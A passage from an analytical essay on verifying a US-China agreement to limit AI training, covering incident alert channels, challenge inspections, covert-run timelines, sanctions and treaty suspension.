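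A phone call also seems to have calmed a false alarm between the United States and China. In October 2020, American intelligence indicated that Chinese officials feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later told the Senate that he had called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming.

Events soon confirmed both messages. The aircraft flew to the Liberty, and the attack on China did not come. If a Chinese official called Washington to say that the building was a chemical plant, no event would soon confirm the claim. Guilty and innocent governments would both deny the accusation, so the denial alone should hardly change the president's estimate.

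The line also has to work when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Beijing called a stray weather balloon, China declined a call from the American defense secretary. An AI incidents hotline would be of "questionable value", according to China-US Focus, because the two countries have had problems with crisis communication before. An earlier channel on AI began in Geneva in May 2024 and did not survive the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

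Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are more hopeful. One of their models is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' militaries meet to discuss safety at sea. They think Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful.

### The alert channel of 2026

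On September 20, 2026, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the idea as a communication channel rather than a treaty, and that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks. Beijing had not answered by September 21.

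Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reported on September 26 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and that their militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

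Bessent wants the channel to let each side send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. An accusation of covert training would instead go from the country that suspects it to the country that may be hiding it. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel for shared risks such as malfunctions, theft and misuse by non-state groups. It would exclude such disputes, because it would send clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state elsewhere.

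The channel could still help if a Chinese company had trained a model above the limit without permission. Beijing could report this before an American satellite found the site, and Washington would be more likely to believe a confession made before an accusation. But Beijing would have to admit that it had failed to police its companies, and might prefer to say nothing.

### What the AI proposals specify

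Cankaya proposes a staged disclosure that ends in a finding of error or malice and would draw on records the operator keeps. If a dispute arises months later, the operator can open more of these records inside a secure facility, and inspectors can check them for alterations against the hashes they received at the time. The records can tie each piece of work to specific hardware and a specific time, so an honest operator could in principle account for every hour of a suspicious week.

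Cankaya asks readers to suggest the stages, drawing on how chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are verified. He therefore does not say how many records would be opened in a second stage, how long that stage would last or who would make the finding. Daley also calls for a "rapid challenge process" and managed access but sets no timetable.

Some disputes also probably cannot end in a finding of either error or malice. The commission in Geneva dropped the radar question without deciding it, and the accusation about Lop Nur is still open after several months. An alarm about a real training run by a rogue company would fit neither finding. A procedure that had to choose between the two would sometimes be wrong, but letting it end without a finding would leave the accuser to decide alone.

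*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft treaty, goes further on enforcement. It lists challenge inspections among the ways to find undeclared chips, along with intelligence, power monitoring and whistleblowers. An executive council, made up at first of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. If one accused the other, either could probably block a finding, whereas the chemical weapons treaty excludes both the accuser and the accused from the vote on an inspection. The draft gives special weight to each country's own efforts to verify compliance, so each government would most likely rely on its own intelligence agencies.

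The enforcement measures that Scher and colleagues list include sanctions, visa bans and steps to "disrupt ASI development if needed" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from If Anyone Builds It, sets out what disruption could involve. A party with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence may take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These are a last resort, and except in an emergency a state should try measures such as sanctions first. The draft also includes a process for resolving disputes, meant to minimize unnecessary protective actions. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured protective action.

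These clauses would restrain a careful government, but they are least effective against a false alarm. In practice, the state that wants to act would judge whether its own evidence was credible, and a president who feared a decisive covert lead would see almost any alarm as an emergency. A promise not to retaliate would also make war seem less likely to the president, who would then need to be less sure of the accusation before an attack looked worthwhile. But China would be very unlikely to keep that promise if the building turned out to be a chemical plant.

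### Days to inspect, months to train

An accused state can clear itself in time only if doing so takes less time than the suspected project would. Under the chemical weapons timetable, inspectors would be in and out of the building in eight and a half days. Real cases have taken longer: six weeks for the Yinhe, eleven weeks for the tremor near Novaya Zemlya, six months for Kumchang-ri and nearly four years for the Soviet silos.

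The length of a covert run would depend on how powerful a model the cheater wants. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier for each chip, the building's 10,000 H100s could match that in 12 days. The run would use four times the draft's limit, but the model would be no more powerful than one anyone can download. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed limits, would take the building almost eight years.

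Better training methods would shorten that time. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold in a year. The table below rounds this to threefold and assumes that the alarm comes at a random moment during the run. If the run lasts T days and clearing the site takes D days, the chance of clearing it before the run ends is 1 − D/T, or zero if D is larger than T.

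| Years of better methods | Time to match a 10^27 FLOP run of today | Inspection of 8.5 days ends first | Six-month negotiation ends first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 years | over 99% | 94% |
| 2 | 11 months | 97% | 44% |
| 3 | 3.5 months | 92% | 0% |
| 4 | 5 weeks | 76% | 0% |
| 5 | 12 days | 29% | 0% |

For the first couple of years, even a slow and contentious process might be good enough. After that, only a procedure that starts automatically would be good enough, and the one treaty procedure that is nearly fast enough has never had a real test. An agreement that also restricted AI research, as Scher and colleagues propose, would slow the movement down the table. An early alarm would also help, because a state needs many months to build and equip a large site, and an analyst who noticed the cooling towers going up could ask about them before any training began.

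A state that finished a covert run might also still lack a decisive lead. The estimates in *Plan A* imply that a covert project would need about 14 years to make a year of progress. If so, six months of negotiation would take less than 4% of that time. Others forecast that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, and Scher and colleagues cite predictions that such systems could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A government that believed this would worry about what the finished model did next. Daley writes that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". For that government, an inspection that found a completed run would come too late.

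The accuser could ask China to cut the building's power while the inspectors traveled. That would stop any training, and satellites could check that the building had cooled. But if the building were really a chemical plant, it would lose production, and some chemical processes are dangerous to stop abruptly. A refusal would therefore be weak evidence of guilt, though a frightened president might give it more weight.

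### Sanctions and suspension

A government could impose sanctions as a step between asking questions and attacking. Sanctions would harm the accuser much less than a war, so it would need less evidence to impose them and would punish innocent states more often. An innocent state might then have no way to get the sanctions lifted. If China were falsely accused of running a covert project, it would have no project to shut down, just as Iraq could not hand over weapons it had already destroyed.

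Sanctions can also damage the evidence. If Washington cut off legal sales of chips, Chinese companies would have more reason to smuggle them, which would leave larger gaps in the chip accounts. China might also reduce the inspectors' access in protest, as Iran did after the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions. The IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the agreement's main limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and ended the inspectors' extra access in 2021. In 2022, after the agency's board criticized it, Iran removed 27 of the inspectors' cameras. The agency then lost track of how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran was making. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. This was not simply a false alarm, because Iran had by then enriched uranium far beyond any ordinary civilian need,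 but each penalty had reduced what outsiders knew about its nuclear program.

Of the graduated penalties that Daley suggests, only extra inspections would produce new evidence, so they are the least likely to strengthen a mistaken suspicion. They would still alarm a state that thought the accuser was using the dispute to spy.

The accuser could also suspend the agreement, and the effect would depend on which part it suspended. In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It said it would keep to the limits, but it stopped sharing data and refused to resume inspections, and the United States withheld its own data in response. The State Department later told Congress that it could not confirm Russia's compliance during 2024 and that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. Russia may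 well have stayed within the limit, but the end of the data exchange was enough to create doubt. Neither government treated that doubt as a reason to attack.

A president worried about the building would be more likely to do the reverse, keeping the inspectors in place but lifting the limit on American training. That would preserve the evidence for a while, but the inspectors in American data centers would now be watching an AI race, and Washington would soon want them out. China would probably resume large training runs too, and American officials could take a quick restart as a sign that it had been preparing to cheat all along.
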